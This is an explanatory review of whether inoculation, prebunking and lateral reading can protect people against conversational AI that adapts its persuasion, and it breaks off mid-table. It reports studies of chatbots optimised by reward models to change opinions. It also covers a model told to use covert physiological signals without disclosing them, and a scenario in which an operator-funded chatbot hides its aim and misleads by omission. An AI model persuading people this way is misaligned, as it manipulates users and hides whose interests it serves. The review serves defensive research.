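# Inoculation, Prebunking and Lateral Reading Against AI Systems That Adapt to the Person

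## What the three methods are and how their success is measured

Psychological inoculation, prebunking and lateral reading are methods for protecting people from misleading or manipulative messages. Inoculation prepares people to resist persuasion by warning them of it and showing them a weakened, refuted example beforehand. Prebunking is the broader term for any warning or refutation given before people meet a misleading message, and inoculation is its best-studied form. Lateral reading means leaving a source to see what independent sources say about it before judging its content. For instance, someone who lands on an unfamiliar health website opens new tabs to look up who runs it instead of reading further down the page.

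Researchers developed these methods for messages that are the same for every reader, such as headlines, posts and adverts. A conversational AI system can change its arguments in response to a person's replies and pursue an aim the person does not know about. How well the methods protect people against such a system depends partly on how each method works. It also depends on what researchers count as success, because experiments measure different things under similar names.

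Persuasion is any attempt to change what someone thinks or does by communicating with them, and much of it is harmless. A doctor who explains why a patient should finish a course of antibiotics is persuading. Manipulation is persuasion that bypasses the person's judgement, for example by hiding the persuader's aim, presenting two options as the only ones, or stirring up more fear than the facts warrant. Scholars draw the line between manipulation and other persuasion in different places, but a true statement can still be manipulative. *Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation* (van der Linden, Albarracín and colleagues, 2025), a consensus statement for the American Psychological Association, gives the example of a *Chicago Tribune* headline about a "healthy" doctor who died two weeks after a COVID-19 vaccination. The headline was technically accurate, but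 it implied that the vaccine caused the death, for which there was no evidence at the time. The story became the most shared on Facebook in the first quarter of 2021.

Honest messages also appeal to authority and emotion. In *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism*, Guo, Ye and colleagues (2026) taught people and language models the persuasion strategies that recur in false claims, and reminded them that such a strategy does not by itself make a claim false. When Google's model Gemini 2.5 Flash was taught the strategies without this reminder, it rated true claims as less believable than before (4.82 instead of 5.26 on a seven-point scale) but rated false claims no lower.

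### McGuire's experiments

Inoculation theory comes from the psychologist William McGuire. *The Effectiveness of Supportive and Refutational Defenses in Immunizing and Restoring Beliefs* (McGuire, 1961) starts from the premise that people tend to protect their beliefs by avoiding counterarguments rather than by building up reasons for what they believe. Beliefs that nobody around them disputes should therefore be the most fragile. McGuire called these beliefs "cultural truisms" and compared someone who holds them to a person raised in a germ-free environment, who is healthy but has no resistance. On this account, a weakened counterargument acts like a weakened virus, provoking the defences without overwhelming them.

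The experiment used 168 students and four health truisms of the time, such as the belief that everyone should brush their teeth after every meal. McGuire told the students they were taking a test of analytic thinking and had them read messages of about 600 words. A "supportive" defence gave two arguments for the belief. A "refutational" defence named two arguments against it and rebutted them. The attack then developed two counterarguments at full strength, either the pair the student had just seen rebutted or a new pair.

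Students who read nothing rated their belief at 12.44 on a 15-point scale, and students who read only the attack rated it at 9.94. Those who had first read a refutation of the same arguments stayed at 12.16. When the attack used new arguments, the refutation gave almost no protection, and belief fell to 9.96. Reading both kinds of defence gave protection that carried over better to new arguments, with belief at 11.51 after the familiar arguments and 11.25 after the new ones.

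The supportive defence on its own raised students' belief to 13.48 before any attack, more than anything else did, but their belief fell to 10.54 after an attack. The students who felt surest were among the least protected, and McGuire concluded that how much a defence directly strengthens a belief is a poor guide to how well that belief resists attack. The same caution applies to any training programme judged by how confident people feel at the end.

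The refutation may have failed against new arguments partly because of timing. Two earlier studies left two days or a week between defence and attack, and in those the refutation did protect against arguments it had not covered. McGuire guessed that people need time to find reasons for a belief they have never had to defend. Researchers now distinguish "refutational-same" from "refutational-different" treatments, and *Psychological inoculation against problematic social media use among adolescents* describes the findings on how they compare as mixed. The difference matters a good deal when the persuader can choose its next argument based on the person's last reply.

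Every attack in the study was an authoritative-sounding mimeographed text that the students had to read. McGuire also thought it risky to extend the results to attacks by friends, or by an authority who is physically present. This limit is directly relevant to conversations with a chatbot, which is neither of these but, unlike the texts in the study, can answer back.

### Threat and refutation

Later work describes an inoculation message as having two parts. One is threat, which *Persuading Others to Avoid Persuasion* defines as the recipients' recognition that their position is vulnerable. Threat motivates them to prepare. Messages usually produce it with a forewarning, a plain statement that someone will try to change the person's mind. Threat is the recipient's reaction, so a forewarning doesn't always produce it, and people can also feel threatened without a forewarning, after seeing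 a good argument against their view. More threat does not mean more resistance. Compton and van der Linden (2026), in *The Role of Humor in Inoculation Theory*, suggest treating threat as a threshold, so that a message has to alarm people enough to make them defend their view but gains little by alarming them further.

The other part is refutational preemption, which presents a weakened form of the argument people are expected to face, together with an answer to it. This gives them a reply and some practice in using it. The weakened argument has to be strong enough that people learn something from seeing it refuted, but not so strong that it might persuade them.

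Researchers soon extended the method from truisms to contested subjects such as politics, vaccines and climate change, where many recipients have already heard the other side and some already agree with it. Compton and van der Linden call inoculation of people who already hold the mistaken view "therapeutic", to distinguish it from the original preventive use. The medical analogy is weaker here, because vaccines are usually given to prevent an infection rather than cure it, but experiments have found effects in these people too.

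### Claims or techniques, reading or doing

A claim-based inoculation refutes one falsehood in advance. Compton and van der Linden describe one against a petition in which many scientists supposedly declared global warming a hoax. The inoculation showed people some of the signatories, including "Charles Darwin" and a member of the Spice Girls. This prepares people for that petition, and perhaps for other petitions, but hardly for a misleading graph of temperatures.

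Technique-based inoculation, or technique training, teaches people to recognise a tactic that recurs across many subjects. Van der Linden describes a video about false dichotomies, in which a speaker pretends that only two options exist, in an extract from his 2023 book *Foolproof* that CREST, a British centre for security research, published online. The video opens with a warning that viewers may be the target of manipulation. It then plays a scene from *Star Wars* in which Anakin Skywalker tells his mentor, "If you're not with me, then you're my enemy", and explains why this does not follow. The video therefore contains a threat, a weakened example and a refutation, but no political claim that a viewer might want to defend.

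Both kinds of inoculation can be passive or active. In passive inoculation, people read a text or watch a video that supplies the refutation. In active inoculation, they produce counterarguments themselves, by writing them or playing a game or quiz. The best-known game, *Bad News*, shows players manipulative tactics in mild, often comic form in a simulated social media feed. Van der Linden and colleagues note that few studies have compared active and passive versions directly.

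Whoever writes a claim-based message has to guess which claim a persuader will make, and whoever writes a technique-based message has to guess the tactic. A persuader could therefore use a claim or tactic that the writer did not expect. Lateral reading requires neither guess, because the reader investigates the source instead of the message. However, the reader needs a source to look up, which is less simple when the message is a chat that nobody else has seen.

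### What an experiment can count as success

Five outcomes recur in the experiments on these defences:

- *Recognising a tactic.* The participant reads a message and names the technique in it, or rates how manipulative it is.
- *Discernment.* The participant judges a mixture of true and false items, or of fair and manipulative ones, and the researcher works out how well the judgements separate the two.
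- *Attitude shift.* The participant rates a position before and after a conversation, usually from 0 to 100, and the researcher takes the difference. Where the position is a factual claim, this is a change of belief.
- *Compliance.* The participant chooses the option that the AI steered them towards, such as a product or an answer to a question.
- *Sharing.* The participant passes a message on or, much more often, states an intention to.

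The evidence does not support treating these outcomes as stages of a single process, in which someone who spots the trick will also recognize the claim as false, keep their opinion, act on that opinion and not spread the falsehood.

People can get better at recognizing persuasion strategies without a clear gain in discernment, the ability to tell true claims from false ones. Guo and colleagues gave some of their 749 American participants a briefing on 13 groups of persuasion strategies, with practice and feedback. When explaining their ratings of false claims, the briefed participants named a strategy from the briefing in 4.1% of explanations, compared with 1.3% for those who had no briefing. The gap between their ratings of true and false claims grew by only 0.23 points on a seven-point scale, which could easily be chance. It grew more, by 0.42 points, on claims about unfamiliar topics,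 where they had little else to go on.

The design of a recognition test can also make a training programme look more effective than it is. *Mean rating difference scores are poor measures of discernment* (Higham, Modirrousta-Galian and Seabrooke, 2023) discusses an experiment on YouTube in which viewers of a short inoculation video had to identify the technique in a statement. Every statement contained one, so a viewer who had begun to see false dichotomies everywhere would have scored just as well as one who had learned to tell them from fair arguments.

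A person's beliefs can change while their discernment, the ability to tell true claims from false ones, stays the same. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation but Build No Lasting Discernment* (2025) reports that talking with an AI system made people believe falsehoods less but gave them no lasting skill at judging others. A person who is excellent at sorting true headlines from false ones may still shift ten points on a tax policy after a conversation made up entirely of accurate, carefully selected facts, because there was nothing false to catch.

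The links from belief to action are weaker still. Van der Linden and colleagues conclude that misinformation typically has very large effects on beliefs, modest effects on attitudes and small effects on intentions, and that few studies measure real behaviour. Compliance may not depend on belief, since someone in a hurry can take the product an assistant lists first without forming any view of its merits. People also share stories they know to be false when they expect social rewards or find the story interesting or funny, so training that corrects beliefs may not change what they share.

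Most of the older evidence covers only part of this list. The meta-analysis *Psychological Inoculation for Credibility Assessment, Sharing Intention, and Discernment of Misinformation* pooled 42 studies with 42,530 participants. Researchers measured how credible people found misinformation in 31 studies, but only 12 studies reported how well people distinguished credible from false material, and only 12 reported intentions to share misinformation. In 35 studies, researchers measured outcomes immediately after the training.

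### Telling better judgement from more doubt

A person can catch more falsehoods either by judging better or by calling more things false, so a measure of discernment has to separate the two. The second is response bias, a general tendency to give one answer regardless of the item. Signal detection theory, which psychologists first used to study the perception of faint signals, measures discernment and response bias separately. Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, illustrate the difference with juries. Changing the definition of "reasonable doubt" in the judge's instructions changes how willing jurors are to convict, but not how well they can tell the guilty from the innocent.

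Suppose that every news item gives a reader some impression of falseness. False items give a stronger impression on average, but the two sets overlap. The reader sets a cut-off and calls everything above it false. Counting "judged false" as the positive response, the hit rate is the share of false items that the reader calls false, and the false-alarm rate is the share of true items that the reader calls false. The function z converts a proportion into standard deviations on a normal curve, so that z(50%) is 0 and z(84%) is about 1. Two formulas follow:

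d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

c = −½ [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

The first, d′ ("d-prime"), is the distance between the average true item and the average false item in the reader's mind, in standard deviations. When d′ is zero, the reader cannot tell true items from false ones. The second, c, is the position of the cut-off relative to the neutral point midway between the two averages. The reader leans towards answering "false" when c is negative and "true" when it is positive.

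Imagine a group that calls 70% of false items and 30% of true items false. Since z(0.70) is 0.52 and z(0.30) is −0.52, d′ is about 1.05 and c is 0. Two training programmes then both raise the hit rate to 80%:

| | False items called false | True items called false | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 70% | 30% | 1.05 | 0 |
| After training A | 80% | 42% | 1.04 | −0.32 |
| After training B | 80% | 30% | 1.37 | −0.16 |

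Training A has made people more suspicious without making them better at telling true items from false ones. They reject ten more of every hundred false items, but also twelve more of every hundred true ones. Training B has made them better at telling the two apart, because they reject the same ten extra false items without rejecting any more true ones. (Its c is slightly negative because the false items now seem falser, which moves the neutral point up while the cut-off stays where it was.) An experimenter who tested only false items would report the same success for both.

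A test with unequal numbers of true and false items can be almost as misleading. Higham and colleagues describe an experiment in which players of *Bad News* rated seven false posts and two true ones. On a test with that mix, scored by the share of correct answers, training A would appear to raise people's accuracy from 70% to 75%.

The formulas assume that impressions of true and false items both follow normal curves with the same spread, and researchers can't check this from a single pair of rates. The formulas also fail when a rate is 0% or 100%, because z is then infinite, so researchers usually adjust such rates slightly before calculating. When participants give ratings instead of yes-or-no answers, researchers can use a more robust measure. They treat each point on the scale in turn as the cut-off, plot the hit rate against the false-alarm rate for each, and take the area under the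 resulting curve (AUC). The AUC usually runs from 0.5, for guessing, to 1, and equals the chance that a person would pick out the false item from a pair with one of each. For the invented group above, it would be 0.77 before training, 0.77 after A and 0.83 after B.

Many studies use a simpler figure, the average rating of true items minus the average rating of false ones. This difference can change even when discernment does not. Higham and colleagues modelled readers whose underlying discernment stayed constant and varied only how they used a seven-point scale. The difference in averages rose from 1.00 to 2.18 when readers favoured the ends of the scale over the middle, while the AUC barely moved. The choice of measure also mattered in an experiment by Guo and colleagues. The gain in average ratings was not significant, but the same participants' AUC, a secondary measure, rose from 76% to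 80%, just past the usual threshold for significance.

The sign of c depends on which response a paper counts as positive. Modirrousta-Galian and Higham (2023), in *Gamified Inoculation Interventions Do Not Improve Discrimination Between True and Fake News*, count "true" as positive, which reverses the sign of c but leaves d′ unchanged. They disagree with Simchon, Zipori and colleagues, who wrote *A Signal Detection Theory Meta-Analysis of Psychological Inoculation Against Misinformation* (2025), about whether inoculation games improve discernment (a change in d′) or only spread doubt (a change in c).

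Attitude shift has the same weakness, and no standard formula corrects it. Suppose an AI system argues for something false, and untrained people move ten points towards its position while trained people move three. The training may have helped people tell when they should be persuaded, or it may only have made them harder to persuade, even of a well-supported conclusion argued honestly. An experimenter can find out which only by including a fair persuader alongside the manipulative one.

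## How a conversational AI adapts its persuasion

An advert is finished before anyone sees it, but a conversational AI writes each message after receiving the person's last reply. The people who build or run it can also change how it argues from one conversation to the next. This section separates five kinds of adaptation because each violates a different assumption behind ordinary prebunking.

| Adaptation | Example | Assumption it breaks |
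|---|---|---|
| Tailoring to known traits | A system has a record that the user has young children, and argues for a tax by its benefits to schools | Everyone will meet much the same message, so one practice example suits them all |
| Answering objections as they arise | The user doubts a figure, and the system defends it | The rebuttal that people have learned ends the argument |
| Switching tactics when one fails | An appeal to fear falls flat, so the system turns to statistics | Someone who has spotted the tactic has dealt with the attempt |
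| Concealing the aim | An assistant presents its operator's preferred product as a neutral recommendation | People can tell when the persuasion they were warned about has begun |
| Improving through training or repeated testing | A developer trains the system on conversations that changed people's minds | Persuaders will keep using the tactics that the course teaches |

One system can do all of these at once. Researchers have studied tailoring and training a good deal, concealment less, and switching tactics hardly at all.

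### What training and prompting add

The most detailed evidence comes from *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, December 2025). In three experiments covering 707 political issues, 76,977 UK adults talked with one of 19 language models. Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100, talked with a model instructed to persuade them, and rated the statement again. They could leave after two turns and still be paid, but on average they stayed for seven turns and nine minutes. The researchers measured persuasion as the difference in final ratings between these participants and a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

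The researchers gave some of the models extra post-training, which is training done after a model has learned from a huge body of text, and tried two methods of making them more persuasive. In supervised fine-tuning, models learned to imitate highly persuasive conversations from the first experiment. The other method used a reward model, a second model trained on 56,283 conversations to predict how much a reply would change the person's mind, given the conversation so far. At every turn, the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies, and the system sent the one with the largest predicted effect.

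| Change | Attitude shift without it (points) | Extra shift (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Newer version of GPT-4o (March 2025 instead of August 2024) | 8.6 | 3.5 |
| Reward model, added to open-source models | 7.3 | 2.3 |
| Instruction to argue with facts and evidence | 8.3 | 2.3 |
| Ten times more computing power in initial training | 10.6 | 1.6 (projected) |
| Reward model, added to commercial models | 9.8 | 0.6 |
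| Personal information about the participant | 8.5 | 0.4 |
| Supervised fine-tuning, open-source models | 7.3 | 0.3 (could be chance) |

The two versions of GPT-4o were about the same size but differed in OpenAI's post-training. With the reward model, a small open-source model, Llama 3.1 8B, was also at least as persuasive as the older GPT-4o, so building an effective persuader does not require a leading laboratory's resources. This kind of training poses a problem for prebunking because a reward model favours whatever has persuaded people before, whether or not it is a named tactic that a course could teach.

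The researchers randomly assigned eight strategies, including the instruction to use facts. That instruction worked better than storytelling, moral reframing and deep canvassing. Political campaigners favour the last two methods. Moral reframing presents a position in terms of the listener's own values, and deep canvassing draws out the listener's experiences. Both did worse than simply telling the model to be as persuasive as it could.

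Conversations with more fact-checkable claims were also more persuasive. When told to use facts, the newer GPT-4o made more than 25 such claims per conversation, compared with fewer than 10 under the other strategies. Across strategies, each additional claim was associated with a further shift of 0.30 points. The number of claims accounted for 44% of the variation in persuasiveness across all experimental conditions, and for 75% among models with their developers' own post-training. The researchers randomised the prompts and the training but not the number of claims, so some of this association could come from other changes in how the models argued.

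The researchers rated 81% of the 466,769 claims they checked as accurate, but the newer GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 78% to 62% when it was told to use facts. Adding the reward model to open-source models lowered their accuracy by about two percentage points. False claims don't seem to have been what persuaded people, though. When the researchers told one model to make up information, its share of false claims rose slightly, but it was no more persuasive. It is more likely that accuracy fell because models that had to produce more and more claims ran out of true ones.

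The researchers also estimated that a system combining the most persuasive settings would shift people's views by 15.9 points on average, and by 26.1 points among those who had disagreed at the start. It would make 22.5 claims per conversation, and 30% of them would be inaccurate.

### Persuading voters

A second paper, published by Lin and colleagues in *Nature* the same month, tested chatbots during real election campaigns. Before the 2024 presidential election, Americans exchanged three rounds of messages with a model that promoted either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025), a commentary on both papers, reports that the model had instructions to be respectful and factual and to fit its arguments to each person's stated preferences. Support for the promoted candidate rose by about two to three points out of 100.

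People who opposed a chatbot's candidate moved further. *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters* (Waldron, 2026) reports that the pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards Harris, roughly four times the effect of traditional adverts tested in the two previous presidential elections. The pro-Trump chatbot moved likely Harris voters 1.51 points towards Trump. In similar experiments with 1,530 Canadians and 2,118 Poles, opposition voters moved by about 10 points. Effects also reached double figures on a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalise psychedelic drugs. Americans may have moved less on Trump and Harris because they had probably heard most of the arguments many times before.

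Lin and colleagues analysed 27 rhetorical strategies in the conversations. Supplying facts was among the strongest predictors of success, while the chatbots used emotional appeals less and gained less from them. When the researchers stopped a model from using facts, it became far less persuasive. This experiment is better evidence that facts matter than a count of claims, because it changed the use of facts directly. Most of the claims were accurate, but the chatbots promoting right-leaning candidates made more inaccurate claims in all three countries.

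The participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, 2025), so this forewarning did not stop people from changing their minds. It may still have reduced the effect, but the experiment had no unwarned group for comparison.

### Talking compared with reading

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues gave some participants a 200-word persuasive text written by the same kind of model instead of a conversation. Reading GPT-4o's text moved people 6.1 points, and talking with the model moved them 2.9 points more. For GPT-4.5, the text moved people 6.9 points and the conversation added 3.6. This difference is the closest measure in these experiments of how much answering objections adds to persuasion. It probably overstates the effect, because a seven-turn conversation also has room for many more claims than a 200-word text.

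*Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) found that neither interactive nor customised messages were clearly more persuasive than a generic one. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues had a much larger sample and could detect smaller differences, so the two results may be compatible.

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared AI systems with 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, whom they paid to research the issues beforehand. The AI systems still moved people 4.6 points further than the debaters did. The debaters took about 95 seconds to write a 54-word reply, while the AI produced 294 words almost instantly. When the researchers limited the AI to human speed and length, it made about 12 fact-checkable claims per conversation instead of 37, and debaters they had since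 coached were just as persuasive. Both sides could answer objections, so the AI's advantage seems to have come from the amount of material it could put in each answer.

This is a problem for a defence based on rehearsed rebuttals. Someone with two prepared replies might face 37 claims in a quarter of an hour, most of them new. Refuting a few arguments in advance can also protect people against other arguments, but it did so in only some of McGuire's experiments.

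### How much personal information adds

Since the Cambridge Analytica scandal, when a consultancy claimed to have targeted voters by personality, much of the worry about digital persuasion has been about tailoring. Sceptics think the worry is exaggerated. In *Our intuitions about political advertising are poor*, Stafford reanalysed data from a study of AI-written adverts matched to people's personalities. Some adverts were far more effective than others, and this difference was much larger than the effect of matching an advert to the reader. A campaign would gain more by finding its best advert and showing it to everyone than by matching adverts to readers.

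There is also a theoretical reason to doubt the value of tailoring. Tailoring helps only if people respond differently to the same message. If an argument works about as well on every group, knowing which group someone belongs to adds little.

The best-known result on the other side comes from *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, an experiment by Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) with about 900 participants. *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026) reports that GPT-4 with personal information about its opponent had 81.2% higher odds of persuading them than a human debater did. The human debater in this comparison had no personal information, so the figure combines the benefit of tailoring with any advantage GPT-4 had without it.

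Other results are mixed. In *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale* (2026), personalised appeals raised more for charity than generic ones in one study but not in another. Appeals personalised to the wrong sort of person did worse than generic ones in both studies. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) found only one study that had explicitly tested personalisation.

The estimate by Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues is much more precise than any of these. They tested three ways of using personal information, which included the participant's initial opinion, a written explanation of it and nine facts such as age and party. On average, personalisation added 0.43 points to a shift of 8.5 (95% confidence interval 0.22 to 0.64), and no method added more than one point in any experiment. The sceptics are right that this kind of tailoring has a small effect, though the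 effect is real and might matter in a close election. Using the newer version of GPT-4o added about eight times as much.

The 0.43 points measure only what a profile adds to a model that is already responding to the person. The models without personal information still read every reply, so if a participant mentioned their children in one message, the model could use that in its next reply. The researchers also didn't test chatbots that had talked with the same person over a long period. *Personalized to Persuade* (2026) notes that ChatGPT and similar assistants now store memories about their users, and suggests that personality traits or moral values might be more useful for tailoring than demographic facts.

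Stafford also argues that being persuaded by facts and evidence is how persuasion ought to work. A shift in attitude alone doesn't prove manipulation, and many people in these experiments may have learned something true and relevant, but they were poor judges of whether they had. In the contest with human experts, Hackenburg and colleagues found almost no correlation (0.05) between the share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate and people's sense that their partner had made things up. People's feeling that they had learned a lot was as strongly associated with inaccurate claims as with accurate ones.

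### Hidden aims and hidden signals

An operator has good reason to conceal a chatbot's purpose. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* reports an experiment in which ChatGPT was less persuasive at correcting misconceptions about economics when people perceived it as politically biased. Commercial aims are just as easy to hide, as in experiments where an AI assistant steers people towards particular books.

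A system can also hide what it is responding to. Wei, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Sensed but Not Told*, had 24 people talk to a chatbot through a virtual-reality headset that measured heart rate and pupil size. Each person had four conversations of six to eight minutes, and in each one GPT-4 Turbo argued against one of their opinions. In two of the four, the model received the sensor readings after every reply, with instructions to infer the person's state, adapt its tone and not mention the signals. Participants learned about the sensing only after the second conversation.

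Before participants knew whether the chatbot had their readings, they rated its persuasiveness at 3.75 out of 7 when it had them and 2.33 when it did not. Across all four conversations, their opinions moved towards the chatbot's position in 25 of 47 conversations with the readings and 12 of 46 without. The average difference was 0.57 points on a seven-point scale, with a confidence interval from 0.06 to 1.07, so the true effect could be tiny.

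After participants learned about the sensing, the chatbot's advantage in the persuasiveness ratings shrank to 0.33 points, which could be chance. Its effect on their opinions did not clearly shrink. One participant who knew about the sensing said, "I couldn't really tell what it was doing with it." These results are weak evidence that disclosure makes people think less of a persuader without protecting them. Disclosure always came halfway through the session, when participants may have been tired or used to the chatbot, and 24 people are too few to detect anything but a large change.

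The experiment also can't show that the chatbot read anyone's emotions correctly. The chatbot always received the readings and the instructions to adapt together, so their effects can't be separated. With sensing on, it also asked fewer questions and made more statements, and this firmer style might have been what persuaded people. GPT-4 Turbo was also an old model by 2026. The study is best read as showing that a chatbot can adapt to signals the user never chose to send, and it gives only a rough indication of how much this helps the chatbot persuade.

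### How long the effects last

Sceptics also argue that lasting manipulation is hard, because one conversation competes with everything else a person hears and most people have little interest in long political discussions with a chatbot.

In the first experiment by Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's initial effect remained after a month. Lin and colleagues found that about a third remained. The longest follow-up so far was in the contest with human experts, where the researchers contacted people again five to ten months later. By then, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was no longer detectable.

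The sceptics are mostly right about single conversations, but a short-lived effect can still matter. Someone seeking a vote or a purchase needs the person's agreement only on the day it happens. In the same series of experiments, an AI persuaded people to give an extra 21 pence of a £1 bonus to Save the Children, while professional fundraisers managed about 7 pence. Neither had a detectable effect on a new donation decision four and a half months later, but by then the first donation had been made. The follow-ups have not tested whether repeated conversations with the same system, such as weekly ones, sustain or add to the effect.

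*When LLMs Manipulate* (Asif, Rosales Laguan and colleagues, 2026) offers weak evidence on repetition. Each of its 120 participants completed twelve tasks involving AI responses, some neutral and others with an appeal to authority, urgency, popularity or the common good. The researchers combined compliance, trust and emotional reaction into an index from 0 to 1, which averaged 0.58 after appeals to authority and 0.22 after neutral responses. A second index, measuring how much the effects persisted after a week, was 0.61 for authority and 0.32 for neutral responses. Exposure to three or more manipulative responses was associated with a 28% lower recovery rate.

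A neutral response has no manipulation to recover from, so an index of 0.32 must partly reflect something else. Participants also saw a mixture of responses, so it is hard to tell which ones caused any effect that remained a week later. The first index does not measure how many people followed the advice. The paper gives two different correlations, 0.71 and 0.90, between that index and the strength of the manipulation. The researchers generated the responses in advance, so the study tested manipulative wording and not a system that adapts to the person.

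### When an emotional appeal fails

Switching tactics during a conversation is the form of adaptation with the least evidence. The reward model used by Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues chose a reply at every turn, but only from replies written under the same strategy, so a conversation that began with storytelling kept using it even if it was going badly.

A town is about to vote on closing its main street to cars. Nadia, who lives there, would put her support for the plan at 70 out of 100. She asks a chatbot on a local information site what the closure would mean. Some shop owners who oppose the plan are paying for the chatbot and have told it to argue against the closure without mentioning them.

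The chatbot begins by describing Nadia's elderly neighbours as frightened, alone and unable to get to the pharmacy. Nadia, who has taken a short course on emotional language, recognises the appeal to fear and replies that she wants facts, not scare stories. The chatbot apologises and tells her about a similar town nearby. In the first six months after that town closed its main street to cars, shop takings fell by 9%, bus journeys took four minutes longer, and most shopkeepers in a survey wanted the cars back. Nadia objects that the street must at least have become safer. The chatbot answers that the town recorded no clear change in road injuries over those six months. By the end, her support has dropped to 55.

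Everything the chatbot told her after its apology was true. But it left out that by the end of the second year takings had passed their old level and injuries had fallen by a third, and that most shoppers in the same survey liked the change. David Rand, a senior author on both the *Nature* and *Science* papers, told Waldron that arguments made of accurate claims can still "mislead by omission".

Nadia's training worked in that she spotted the tactic it had taught her. It also prompted her to tell the chatbot which kind of argument she would accept, and in the experiments that kind was more persuasive. From then on, the chatbot used no emotional language for her to detect. She didn't notice that someone with an interest in the vote had chosen a six-month period, and shopkeepers over shoppers. Catching the chatbot once might even have made her trust its figures more. A course that covered selective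 evidence would have given her a name for the tactic, but it could not have told her what was missing. The second-year figures appear nowhere in the conversation, so she would have had to suspect that they existed and look for them elsewhere.

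## Training people to recognise manipulation techniques

Nadia's course on emotional language was an example of technique training. Such training is appealing because a trainer who can't predict the next falsehood can still make a good guess at how someone will promote it. Researchers largely agree that it helps people name the tactics they have studied, but they disagree about whether it helps people tell true from false. This question matters a good deal for chatbots, because their most persuasive arguments in recent experiments consisted mainly of accurate facts.

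### What the learner sees and does

Roozenbeek, van der Linden and colleagues (2022), in *Psychological inoculation improves resilience against misinformation on social media*, tested five videos they had made with Jigsaw, a part of Google. Each lasts about a minute and a half and covers one technique: emotionally manipulative language, incoherent arguments, false dichotomies, scapegoating, or attacks on a person instead of their argument. Like the *Star Wars* video on false dichotomies, each contains a warning, a weakened example and a refutation. The examples are harmless and funny, and one used to show incoherence comes from the cartoon *Family Guy*. The researchers kept politics out of the videos so that viewers would not feel they had to defend their own side.

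Viewers only have to watch a video. Afterwards they should remember what the technique looks like and why it is no reason to believe a claim. Suppose someone who has seen the false-dichotomy video reads a post arguing that the country must either improve its schools or deal with street crime. To benefit from the lesson, they have to notice unprompted that the post offers only two options, and then think of a third, such as doing both. They can't learn from the lesson whether the schools are bad or crime is rising.

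Learners have to do more in the game *Bad News*, which more than a million people have played. *Re-examining the bad news game* (Seabrooke, Modirrousta-Galian and Higham, 2025) describes how the player acts as someone who spreads misinformation to gain followers and credibility. The game shows Twitter-style posts, and the player chooses what to do next. It rewards players who choose a manipulative tactic and encourages those who hold back to try one. Players can earn six badges, for discrediting opponents, using emotional language, polarising groups, impersonating people through fake accounts, spreading conspiracy theories, and trolling (provoking outrage).

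Players should finish the game knowing the six tactics because they have used each one. However, they get little practice in recognising honest news, which critics consider a serious omission.

### What the videos achieved

In six experiments, Roozenbeek and colleagues randomly assigned 6,484 American adults to watch one of the videos or a video about freezer burn. (The paper gives the total as 6,464, but its six samples add up to 6,484.) Everyone then saw ten invented social media posts, each chosen at random to be either a manipulative version or a neutral one on the same subject. They rated from 1 to 7 how far they agreed that each post used the technique, that it was trustworthy and that they would share it. The posts covered different topics from the videos, so nobody could do well just by remembering the example.

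The table shows how much each video widened the gap between ratings of manipulative and neutral posts. The effects are given as Cohen's *d*, the difference between two groups' averages in standard deviations. If *d* is 0.2, the average trained person scores higher than about 58% of untrained people, rising to about 69% if *d* is 0.5.

| Video | Recognising the technique | Judging trustworthiness | Willingness to share |
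|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional language | 0.49 | 0.25 | 0.21 |
| Emotional language, repeated a year later | 0.67 | 0.44 | 0.34 |
| Incoherence | 0.62 | 0.19 | 0.10 (could be chance) |
| False dichotomies | 0.68 | 0.32 | 0.22 |
| Scapegoating | 0.28 | 0.10 (could be chance) | 0.11 (could be chance) |
| Attacks on the person | 0.45 | 0.19 | 0.19 |

The gains were largest for the skill the videos taught most directly. The average viewer of the false-dichotomy video did better than about 75% of the control group at recognising false dichotomies, but better than only 59% at deciding what to share, which is still a respectable effect for a ninety-second video. Gains in confidence did not closely match gains in skill. The scapegoating video raised people's confidence (0.35) more than their ability to recognise scapegoating (0.28), while the incoherence video greatly improved recognition but barely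 changed confidence.

The manipulative posts in these experiments were not necessarily false, so participants who trusted them less were judging the wording or logic, not whether the posts were true. The researchers also measured discernment as a difference between average ratings, which is less reliable than the AUC.

The researchers then ran two of the videos as adverts on YouTube, where 967,347 people watched for at least 30 seconds. Within a day, the researchers asked some of these viewers which technique a single headline contained, and compared their answers with those of similar users who had not seen the adverts. They collected 22,632 answers in all. The adverts improved recognition by about 5% on average. On Cohen's *h*, a measure like *d* for differences between percentages, the effect was 0.09, slightly below the 0.10 that the researchers had set in advance as the smallest effect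 of interest. The false-dichotomy video had a larger effect (0.13) than the one on emotional language (0.05).

Only about one in 25 of the viewers who were offered the question answered it. The test also included no fair headlines, so it can't show whether viewers became better at recognising manipulation or just more suspicious of headlines in general. Even a small effect might be worth five cents a view, but only if it improves viewers' judgement.

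### Better judgement or more doubt

In early studies of *Bad News*, players rated false headlines as less reliable after the game than before it, and researchers took this as evidence that the game had protected them. In 2023, Modirrousta-Galian and Higham reanalysed the data from five studies of *Bad News* and another game, *Go Viral!*, using methods that separate discernment from response bias. Where the true and false headlines were comparable, neither game made players better at telling them apart. Players became more likely to call any headline false. Graham, Skov and colleagues found much the same in a new experiment with 353 Canadian students (*Mixed News about the Bad News Game*, 2023).

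Seabrooke and colleagues later collected the results of these and other tests. The table shows some of the results for people who played the game, again as values of *d*.

| Experiment | Gain in discernment | Shift towards answering "false" |
|---|---|---|
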